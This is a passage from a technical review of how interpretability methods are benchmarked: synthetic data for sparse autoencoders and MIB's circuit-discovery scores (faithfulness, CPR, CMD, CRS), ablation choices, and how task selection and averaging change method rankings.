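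A better check is whether a ranking on artificial data predicts results on real models that weren't used to design the data. Choi and colleagues provide some evidence from sparse probing with one latent, using autoencoders with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128. Matching Pursuit scores 0.67 on both language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, the lowest of all the methods, while Matryoshka scores 0.72 and 0.74. On the image models CLIP and DINOv2, which use a different scoring scale, Matching Pursuit scores higher, with 0.49 and 0.44 compared with Matryoshka's 0.42 on both.

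*SynthSAEBench*'s ranking of the two designs therefore matches the language results, and the ranking in Choi and colleagues' simplest setting matches the image results. This could be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that language models have a stronger hierarchy or more uneven features than image models. Matching Pursuit may also have been at a disadvantage, because Choi and colleagues trained it with 10 or 32 selection steps but in testing kept selecting latents until it reached the target L0. Matryoshka trails BatchTopK by 0.01 on both language models, so these results do not support its lead over BatchTopK.

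A measure that tracks the true features without requiring knowledge of them can also connect artificial and real data. Choi and colleagues propose consistency, the similarity between the dictionaries a method learns from different random seeds. Across their artificial tests, consistency of directions correlates with the direction score at 0.90. On the four real models, Matching Pursuit is the most consistent of the six existing designs (0.82 on average) and Matryoshka the least (0.53), so adding consistency to SAEBench would count against Matryoshka.

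But a method can consistently learn the wrong features. With 3,072 features and $\beta = 0.7$, Matching Pursuit's dictionaries have a similarity of 0.60 to each other but only 0.25 to the true features. Duplicate latents can also inflate consistency, and about a quarter of Matching Pursuit's latents on the real models are duplicates or never activate.

Artificial data are more useful for finding faults in a metric than for certifying it. The oracle result is enough on its own to show that SCR can penalize a perfect dictionary. Sparse probing's good correlations on artificial data do not establish that it works on Gemma, where the number of features, their overlap and the shape of any hierarchy are unknown. Some concepts in real models may not correspond to single directions. A ranking of architectures is more likely to apply to a real model if it holds on both flat and hierarchical data,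 with equal and uneven frequencies, than if it comes from a single dataset. Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK has not met that standard.

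## Choosing how to score a circuit

SAEBench has eight metrics, but MIB's circuit track has two, CPR and CMD. Both are computed from faithfulness, but they can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. The ranking also depends on which circuit sizes count most and on what replaces the rest of the model during the test. The most direct check on these scores uses small transformers with known circuits.

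### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

A language model gives every possible next token a logit, a raw score that a final step converts into a probability. MIB measures performance on a task by the logit difference $m$, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the paired input. After "The keys on the cabinet", for example, it would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

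$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the intact model's logit difference, $m(C)$ is the logit difference when every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the paired input, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference when every edge in the model does. If $m(N)$ is 3, $m(C)$ is 2 and $m(\varnothing)$ is −1, faithfulness is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75.

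Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components of a model lower the correct answer's logit, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the whole model. If the circuit in the example had a logit difference of 5, its faithfulness would be 1.5.

Whether this overshoot is desirable depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier papers used faithfulness with two different aims. In some, the aim was to find the components that help a model perform a task, while in others it was to find every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. MIB has a score for each aim.

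Both scores use circuits of ten sizes, with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, then

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. MIB approximates both by joining the ten measured points with straight lines.

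Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size below 100%, and method B's have 1.3. At 100% the circuit is the whole model, so both have 1. B then ranks first on CPR, where higher is better (1.22 against 0.85), but A ranks first on CMD, where lower is better (0.15 against 0.22). This is a trade-off, since B's circuits favour the correct answer more strongly and A's behave more like the model.

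In MIB's results, a method can do well on both CPR and CMD because each measure uses a different set of circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the edges with the highest scores. For CMD, they add the edges with the largest scores regardless of sign, so edges that work against the correct answer can enter early. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI with Gemma-2 2B. No single set of circuits could get both scores, because any area above 1 counts towards CMD as well as CPR. Scoring one set of circuits on both measures is therefore a harder test than the one reported in MIB's tables.

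Neither score shows whether a circuit works on individual examples. Faithfulness is an average over examples, so a circuit that doubles the model's logit difference on half of them and reduces it to zero on the rest can have a faithfulness of 1 and add nothing to CMD. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found a similar problem in the best-known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average, but scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

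The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, the circuit's are 2 and 2, and the fully ablated model's are zero. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 0.89, while averaging the two ratios gives 2.25. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. A paper should state which version it uses.

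### How much each circuit size counts

Seven of MIB's ten circuit sizes contain 10% of the edges or fewer, but they have little effect on CPR or CMD because both are areas measured on a linear scale of circuit size. The range from 20% to 100% makes up 80% of the width, and the last interval alone makes up half. The table shows how much each measurement counts. Its last column is for the circuit recognition score (CRS), a newer alternative described below.

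| Share of edges in the circuit | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight in CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (four sizes) | 1.4% | 39% |
| 2% to 10% (three sizes) | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 11% |
| 100% | 25% | 9% |

A quarter of the weight in CPR goes to the complete model, where every method has a faithfulness of 1. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a random ordering of components gets a CPR of about 0.25 for this reason alone. MIB's random circuits score between 0.25 and 0.32.

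Finding a much smaller circuit raises a method's CPR very little, even though the field tries to trace behaviour to a small part of a model. Suppose one method reproduces the model's behaviour with 0.1% of the edges, while another recovers nothing at 2% and everything at 5%. The first method's smallest working circuit is fifty times smaller, but its CPR is only 0.034 higher. The second method could overtake it by raising faithfulness from 1 to 1.1 at the 50% size, which would add 0.04 to its CPR.

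The definition of circuit size also affects the ranking. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a task uses 3 of an attention head's 200 outgoing edges, a method that scores edges can include just those 3, but a method that scores nodes has to include all 200. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably why node-level circuits score poorly. A researcher who wants a short list of heads may reasonably count nodes instead.

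Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose CRS to give small circuits more weight. For circuit sizes $\ell_1$ to $\ell_J$,

$$\mathrm{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a circuit from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as doubling it from 50% to 100%. Because of the cap, values above 1 earn no extra credit.

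The example uses two ways of ranking the attention heads of Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement. Circuits built from the first ranking recover the behaviour from the smallest size onward, while those built from the second recover nothing until they contain about 1% of the heads, and then overshoot.

| Score (higher is better) | Early recovery | Late recovery with overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
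| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

CPR and CMD both rank the late curve higher, although the gap on CMD is tiny. CRS reverses the order by a wide margin.

CRS has its own arbitrary features. Because of the cap, it doesn't penalize overshoot, so in the earlier toy case it would rank method B first, as CPR does. Its logarithmic scale also has no natural starting point. If the smallest circuit had 0.01% of the edges instead of 0.1%, the added range would take up about a quarter of the scale.

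Arora and colleagues propose another logarithmic score, compactness, which replaces faithfulness with the share of examples on which the circuit gives the correct answer a higher logit than the alternative. Two older mask-learning methods, when trained for a single sparsity level, did well on CPR but had lower compactness than a basic gradient method. Compactness avoids overshoot altogether, but Arora and colleagues note that the logit difference can detect partial effects too small to change the answer.

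### Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner on MIB

The choice of score determines which of two leading methods does better in a recent comparison. Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) is a form of mask learning. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size and adjusts the component scores so that a circuit of that size, made of the highest-scoring components, preserves the behaviour. A single training run therefore ranks the components for circuits of every size.

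On MIB, Arora and colleagues train MAttr to maximize the logit difference, even beyond the model's own level. Its edge-level version leads the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would score 1.

JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, instead learns which sets of components cause the greatest loss of performance when their activations are replaced. Testing whole sets helps it find components with backups. If a second component takes over whenever the first fails, removing the first alone has little effect, but removing both shows that they matter.

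Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures to faithfulness. *Kill* is the share of task performance lost when they replace the circuit's activations and leave the rest of the model intact. *Net* is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. They summarize each measure across circuit sizes in three ways: the area under the curve (as in CPR), the distance from 1 (as in CMD), and CRS. The table shows which method scores best over twelve pairings of model and task from MIB, counting addition and subtraction separately.

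| Measure | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | MAttr | JuntaLearner | MAttr |
| Kill | JuntaLearner | JuntaLearner | JuntaLearner |
| Net | JuntaLearner | JuntaLearner | JuntaLearner |
| Sum of all three | MAttr | JuntaLearner | Nearly tied |

Most of MAttr's lead on CPR for faithfulness comes from overshoot, which CMD penalizes heavily. Over the twelve pairings, CMD averages about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr (the sums of 1 − CMD are 9.1 and 1.0). Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75 in Mueller and colleagues' edge-level tests, so CMD makes MAttr's circuits look worse than random.

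That conclusion would be misleading. MAttr's average faithfulness curve rises earlier than JuntaLearner's, and it wins on CRS, so it is clearly finding components that matter. Its poor CMD is to be expected, because its circuits were trained to maximize the logit difference. MAttr can use other training objectives, so a fairer CMD test would train it to match the model's output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the mixed results, including those on kill, may reflect how the methods were trained. MAttr learns by replacing everything outside a circuit, as faithfulness does, while JuntaLearner learns by replacing the circuit itself, as kill does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also designed JuntaLearner together with kill, net and the CRS summary, which could favour their own method. But CRS still ranks MAttr first on MIB's faithfulness test.

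The comparison is small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used one training seed for each pairing and did not tune JuntaLearner's settings. For some multiple-choice tasks, kill and net were computed from as few as 17 test pairs. They excluded MLPs from both measures because replacing the first-layer MLP of GPT-2 small disrupts every task. They compared node-level circuits, while MAttr's leading leaderboard entry is edge-level.

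### How the choice of ablation affects the score

All these faithfulness scores depend on the values that replace activations outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues made this problem well known in 2024 by retesting the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found the circuit had replaced whole nodes with average activations, only at certain tokens, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

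Every test used the same circuit and language model. Replacing edges instead of nodes gave a much higher score, with a median well over 100%. Using values from another prompt tended to lower the score, as did replacing activations at every token.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about each token's position. The circuit needs this edge if the ablation replaces its value with zeros, because that destroys the position information. It doesn't need the edge if the ablation uses the value from another prompt, since the positions are the same in both prompts.

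Earlier work had tested three discovery algorithms against the circuit needed under zero ablation, although the algorithms ablated by substituting values from other prompts. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms with the circuit needed under their own ablation method, and all three recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

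MIB avoids inconsistent comparisons by testing every method on the same paired inputs. This may favour methods that also use those inputs to find circuits. On IOI with GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it uses paired inputs for discovery, 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected paired inputs to do better, partly because discovery then resembles the test. They also argue that paired inputs isolate the relevant distinction more precisely, which would be a real advantage.

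MIB's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because MIB tests every circuit with paired inputs. Using paired inputs for discovery also doesn't always give a better score. On IOI with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, EAP's CPR is 0.26 with paired inputs and 0.71 with averages.

One way to check a ranking is to score the same circuits under two or three ablations and see whether the order holds. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reports several complementary checks instead of one faithfulness score, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The paper cites Miller and colleagues for this claim, but their main experiments changed the scores of known circuits and did not rank discovery methods on a language model.

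### When faithfulness ranks the worse circuit higher

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of reversals. It compares pairs of circuits of equal size and counts how often the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduces the model's behaviour less well. Its main faithfulness score uses KL divergence to compare the circuit's predicted probabilities with the model's.

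They judged behaviour separately, by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, they instead counted how often the circuit chose an end year later than the start year. In both cases, they gave edges outside the circuit values from other prompts, a procedure called resampling. They kept this test the same whenever they changed the ablation used to measure faithfulness.

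The first experiment started with published circuits for four tasks in small pretrained language models and swapped some of each circuit's components for others, keeping its size constant. With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros. That is slightly worse than choosing at random. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on behaviour by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

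They then compared circuits from four discovery methods on the same tasks: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which removes edges one at a time) and Edge-SP (which learns a mask). The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same method when they used resampling.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of behaviour in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
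| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

The misranking rates sound more serious than the losses. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. They set no minimum gap for a misranking, so some misrankings could be noise. EAP-IG may have the highest misranking rate partly because its circuits average 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, which leaves little room for one to be much better than another.

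Noise is less likely to explain the results with zero ablation. Among the edited circuits for the four tasks, 10,607 of 16,234 misranked pairs had a gap of at least five points, compared with only 333 of 2,879 with resampling.

The findings also hold for the logit difference, on which MIB bases its scores. Geng and colleagues gave circuits with a larger logit difference a higher score, so overshooting raises the score, as it does with CPR. Their score misranked 16.4% of the pairs of discovered circuits with resampling, compared with 18.0% for the KL score. For edited IOI circuits, the rate rose from 2.9% with resampling to 78.7% with zero ablation. A benchmark that combined the logit difference with zero ablation could therefore put most pairs of circuits for a standard task in the wrong order, at least by this measure of behaviour.

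Geng and colleagues argue that replacing outside signals distorts the conditions in which a circuit operates, but the measure of behaviour they use to decide which circuit is better depends on the same kind of replacement. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling give different results for many circuits, but it does not by itself show that resampling is right.

The main defence offered for the measure is that scores fall as more of a circuit is changed. The published IOI circuit gives the model's answer 99% of the time. Edited versions average 98.96% after one swap and 47.73% after three quarters of the components are changed. Circuits built into artificial models score at least 97%. These results make resampling a reasonable standard for IOI. It is less convincing for completing Python documentation, where the published circuit matches the model only 34% of the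 time.

The objection is weaker when both measurements use resampling, because the choice of ablation then cannot explain the disagreement. But the scores can still differ because one measures whether probabilities match and the other measures whether answers match. A small change in probability can alter the top answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a larger change elsewhere may leave it the same. Some misrankings could therefore occur even if the missing signals cause no distortion.

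Geng and colleagues tested for distortion by restoring some of the model's own signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs of circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then ranked higher on faithfulness for both the original prompts and new ones. This suggests the surrounding signals can determine the ranking. However, the team tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and the same search might also reverse some correct rankings. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it would not compute on its own, so Geng and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic, not a replacement for faithfulness.

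### Scoring methods against a known circuit

Even a perfect measure of behaviour might not identify the right circuit. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG on ten models from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain specified circuits. On every model, the circuits EAP-IG found matched the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the built-in circuit did. EAP-IG produced between 25 and 30 different circuits for each model, and at most one of these could be the built-in circuit.

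Mueller and colleagues followed the InterpBench approach to train MIB's small IOI transformer. It has six layers with four attention heads each and uses a simplified version of the circuit from GPT-2 small. On this model they score methods by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) rather than by faithfulness. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ordering scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

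| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, paired inputs | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

On the other models, EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average by both CPR and CMD, but here it trails EAP-IG-activations by 0.10. In each of the four ordinary language models, the two methods' CMD scores on IOI differ by at most 0.01. Two methods can therefore have almost identical faithfulness scores but differ in how well they identify the edges of a known circuit.

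The ranking of ablations also changes. EAP does slightly better here with average activations or optimal ablation than with paired inputs, although paired inputs usually give it a better CMD. This is some evidence that part of the advantage of paired inputs in MIB comes from using the same inputs for discovery and testing.

However, these results come from one small artificial model. Random scores got an AUROC of 0.44 when the expected value is 0.50, so chance may account for differences of several hundredths. AUROC also depends on how all edges are ordered, including thousands of comparisons that don't affect which edges enter a small circuit. A method could rank the most important edges first and still have a modest AUROC.

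Exact edge patching, the method EAP approximates, scores well below chance, which is especially puzzling. Reversing its ranking of edges would raise its AUROC to 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its weak results may come from using fewer examples or from testing each edge in isolation. Neither obviously explains why the circuit's edges would systematically score lower than the others, so the calculation is worth checking before anyone uses it to judge the method.

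A known circuit may also have more than one correct list of edges. InterpBench defines its circuits in terms of nodes, and Geng and colleagues found that copying the listed edges into an edge-based test could leave out part of the computation. For one model, they had to expand the list from 30 edges to 587 before it reproduced the original circuit's outputs. An AUROC calculated with the short list would count the other 557 edges as mistakes.

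## Choosing tasks and averages for circuit-discovery methods

Even on a single metric, CMD, any of three closely related circuit-discovery methods can rank first in MIB's published results, depending on which tasks are included and how their scores are averaged. All three beat the weaker methods on every task. Newer methods have overtaken them on CPR, by margins ranging from trivial to very large.

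### Three methods on eleven pairings of model and task

The table gives the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report on the public test set for EAP with paired inputs and for the two forms of EAP-IG. Lower scores are better. For the mean rank, tied methods each receive the average of the places they occupy.

| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
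| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MCQA | Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
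| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Mean score | | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Mean rank | | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best mean score. EAP-IG-activations has the worst mean score but the best mean rank. Pairwise majority gives the same result as mean rank. EAP-IG-activations beats EAP-IG-inputs in four columns, loses in three and ties in four.

The disagreement comes from EAP-IG-activations' two scores on ARC with Llama, 0.30 and 0.37. They make up almost two thirds of the method's total but count as only two last places in its mean rank. All three methods score 0.04 on ARC Easy with Gemma, so the weakness does not extend to science questions in general.

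### Which tasks decide the winner

The next table shows the mean CMD after dropping each task, and after averaging within tasks or models first so that each counts equally.

| What the average covers | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven columns | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Without both ARC sets | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Without IOI | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.137 |
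| Without arithmetic | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.104 |
| Without MCQA | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| Tasks equally, ARC as two tasks | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.129 |
| Tasks equally, ARC as one task | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.085 |
| Models equally | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.067 |

Counting the ARC sets separately gives five tasks, and there are 31 ways to choose one or more of them. Of the 16 selections that include IOI, EAP-IG-inputs ranks first in 12 and EAP-IG-activations in the other 4. Of the 15 without IOI, EAP ranks first alone in 11 and ties for first in two more. Someone who built a benchmark without IOI would probably conclude that integrated gradients are not worth the extra computation.

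IOI's influence comes mostly from its Qwen column, where EAP scores 0.15 and EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.02. Dropping only that column puts EAP first, by 0.068 to 0.073, while dropping any other single column leaves EAP-IG-inputs in the lead.

The number of columns for each task or model also determines its weight in the average. IOI has four columns because all four models can do it, and Llama has five because it can do every task. Neither count reflects a judgement about importance. EAP has the best mean when only Llama's columns are averaged, and EAP-IG-activations has the best mean when only Qwen's are.

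Accuracy thresholds also affect each task's weight, because they determine which model-task pairings become columns. Arad and colleagues explain that MIB uses pairings in which the model's accuracy is at least 75%. Qwen is excluded from ARC Easy because its accuracy there is 73%. Llama completes only 71% of the IOI sentences correctly when it can write any word, but 100% when it only has to choose between the candidate names. A stricter or looser reading of the threshold would therefore change the columns.

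### Rounding, noise and the choice of rivals

The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, so each could be off by up to 0.005. Rounding is unlikely to reverse EAP-IG-inputs' lead over EAP on the mean score, because the totals differ by 0.08 and random rounding errors would typically change that difference by about 0.014. Rounding could easily reverse the two methods when the five tasks count equally, because the gap is then about 0.001. The majority vote could also change, because a third decimal might break the four ties between the two forms of EAP-IG, and EAP-IG-inputs would win the vote if it won three of them.

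Mueller and colleagues give no error bars for these methods, but the methods' scores on the private test set are a rough check. Of the 33 scores in the table, 30 change by 0.01 or less. The three larger changes all make EAP worse, and the biggest is on ARC Easy with Llama, from 0.11 to 0.20. The means become 0.092 for EAP, 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.094 for EAP-IG-activations.

Mean score and mean rank therefore still conflict when the test examples change, and EAP-IG-activations still wins when ARC is excluded. When IOI is excluded, however, EAP no longer wins, and EAP-IG-inputs leads on the private set by 0.093 to 0.109. The poor results of EAP-IG-activations on ARC with Llama look like a real weakness, while EAP's apparent strength on the tasks other than IOI may be partly luck.

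The check is less informative about what would happen if researchers found the circuits from different training examples. Arad and colleagues report that one team in the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition, Nikankin and colleagues, found that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive in one sample from a task and negative in another. For CPR, MIB builds circuits from the highest scores, so such an edge could enter a small circuit in one run and be left until last in the next. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues that found high variance across inputs in gradient-based scores in general. Repeating discovery on several resampled training sets would show how much of a gap in CMD this variation can explain.

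The mean ranks also depend on which methods are compared. If we add EAP with average activations, which scores worse than the other three on most columns but beats EAP-IG-activations on both ARC sets with Llama, the mean ranks become 2.05 for EAP-IG-activations, 2.09 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.14 for EAP. The order stays the same, but the lead of EAP-IG-activations shrinks by two thirds even though no score has changed.

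### Results that hold under every weighting

In every column, the three edge-based methods have a lower CMD than random circuits and both node-based versions of attribution patching, so they rank higher on CMD whatever the choice of tasks or weights. The highest CMD among the three is 0.37, and the lowest for random circuits is 0.68.

The winner among the three methods is clearer on CPR. EAP-IG-inputs has a mean rank of 1.14 and a mean CPR of 1.56, compared with 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for EAP. It has the highest average on each of the five tasks, so it comes first in all 31 selections.

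However, the advantage of edges over nodes is less certain on CPR. On MCQA, node-based attribution patching with integrated gradients averages a CPR of 1.45 over the three models, compared with 1.28 for EAP-IG-inputs. If a benchmark had only MCQA, scoring nodes would look better under CPR and scoring edges would look better under CMD. CPR values above 1 require some overshoot, so this result does not show that the node-based circuits match the model's behaviour more closely.

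### Missing entries for costly methods

UGS, exact edge patching and EAP with optimal ablation have scores for only three of the eleven task-model pairings: IOI on GPT-2 and Qwen, and MCQA on Qwen. On the larger models, UGS needs too much memory and the other two take too long. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, a limit they call arbitrary and do not impose on entrants.

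Averaging each method's available scores can rank methods badly wrong when they were tested on different cells. UGS has a mean CMD of 0.087 on its three cells, which looks better than the 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations on all eleven. But on the three cells they share, EAP-IG-activations averages 0.030, tying with UGS on one and beating it on the other two. UGS seems to win because it was not tested on ARC with Llama.

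The gaps fall on the larger models and harder tasks, so they are not random. Limiting the leaderboard to the cells that all methods share makes the comparison fair, but leaves only two small models. We can't tell from these scores whether UGS would do well on Llama. A ranking should list a method with gaps separately, along with the cells it covers, instead of ranking it with methods that ran on everything.

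### Different prompts for the same task

Each of MIB's tasks is a selection of prompts, and the prompt format alone can change whether a model can do the task. Qwen answers every multiple-choice question correctly when the options are labelled A to D, but only 52% of them when Mueller and colleagues replace the labels with random letters.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the sentence structure, complexity or kind of words. For instance, IOI had versions with two and three people, and others with single letters in place of names. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version in up to three language models, keeping 5% of the edges.

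They then compared pairs of circuits. They counted a circuit from version A as failing on version B if it was less faithful there than B's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. The table gives the results for 136 pairs.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
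| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the failures are large. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model does entity binding, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

Mixing prompts from different tasks does not reveal the problem. When Rai and colleagues combined addition and entity binding in one dataset, EAP-IG returned a single circuit for Llama that scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the circuits found for each task separately, so a high score on a varied dataset does not mean that the method has found one mechanism.

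These experiments show that a circuit may not generalize beyond the prompts used to find it. They do not show that the ranking of methods changes, because all the circuits for the 32 versions came from EAP-IG. MIB's entrants all use the same prompts, so the comparison is fair. But IOI, the task that determines whether EAP or EAP-IG-inputs ranks higher, also had the most pairs in which neither circuit transferred. A benchmark could report several versions of IOI as separate columns and check whether the same method scores best on each.

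Circuits can have different edges and still work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data of five Pythia models. They extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, a method that removes edges. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but so did repeated extractions for words of the same frequency. The circuits worked about as well on the other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of their performance. Counting shared edges is therefore a poor test of whether a method is stable, and running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better one.

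Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, made the same point more forcefully by searching for circuits that overlap as little as possible. They found two for IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits share only 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. However, the test set everything outside the circuit to zero and required only that the right name get a higher probability than the wrong one, which is a looser standard than matching the model's logit difference.

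Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks like MIB are built on the assumption that each task has a single minimal mechanism. The objection applies more strongly to comparisons with a known circuit, where a method would lose points for finding an equally good alternative. Both circuits would get credit under CPR and CMD, which measure only size and performance. If many circuits work, the ranking can still show which method is best at finding one of them, but the top-ranked method has not necessarily found the mechanism the model uses.

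### Ensembles in the 2025 competition

The BlackboxNLP 2025 competition tested whether outside teams could improve on MIB's own results. In the circuit track, Mondorf and colleagues entered ensembles, which combine several methods:

- **Parallel** averages the edge scores from EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG.
- **Sequential** uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for mask learning.
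- **Hybrid** averages the scores from all four, meaning the three EAP variants and the mask-learning result.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. They resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores changed sign, then reserved a share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. They also replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimization procedure.

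The table compares these entries on the three cells for which all of them have scores.

| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: MCQA, Qwen | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.030 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.037 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.040 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.030 |
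| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.037 |

The hybrid ensemble has the best CPR on all three cells, though it is tied on one. Its gain is large on IOI but only 0.03 on MCQA. On CMD it only matches EAP-IG-activations, one of the methods it averages. The parallel ensemble does much better than EAP-IG-inputs on IOI and much worse on MCQA, so averaging does not help on every task. None of the ensembles has a score on Gemma or Llama.

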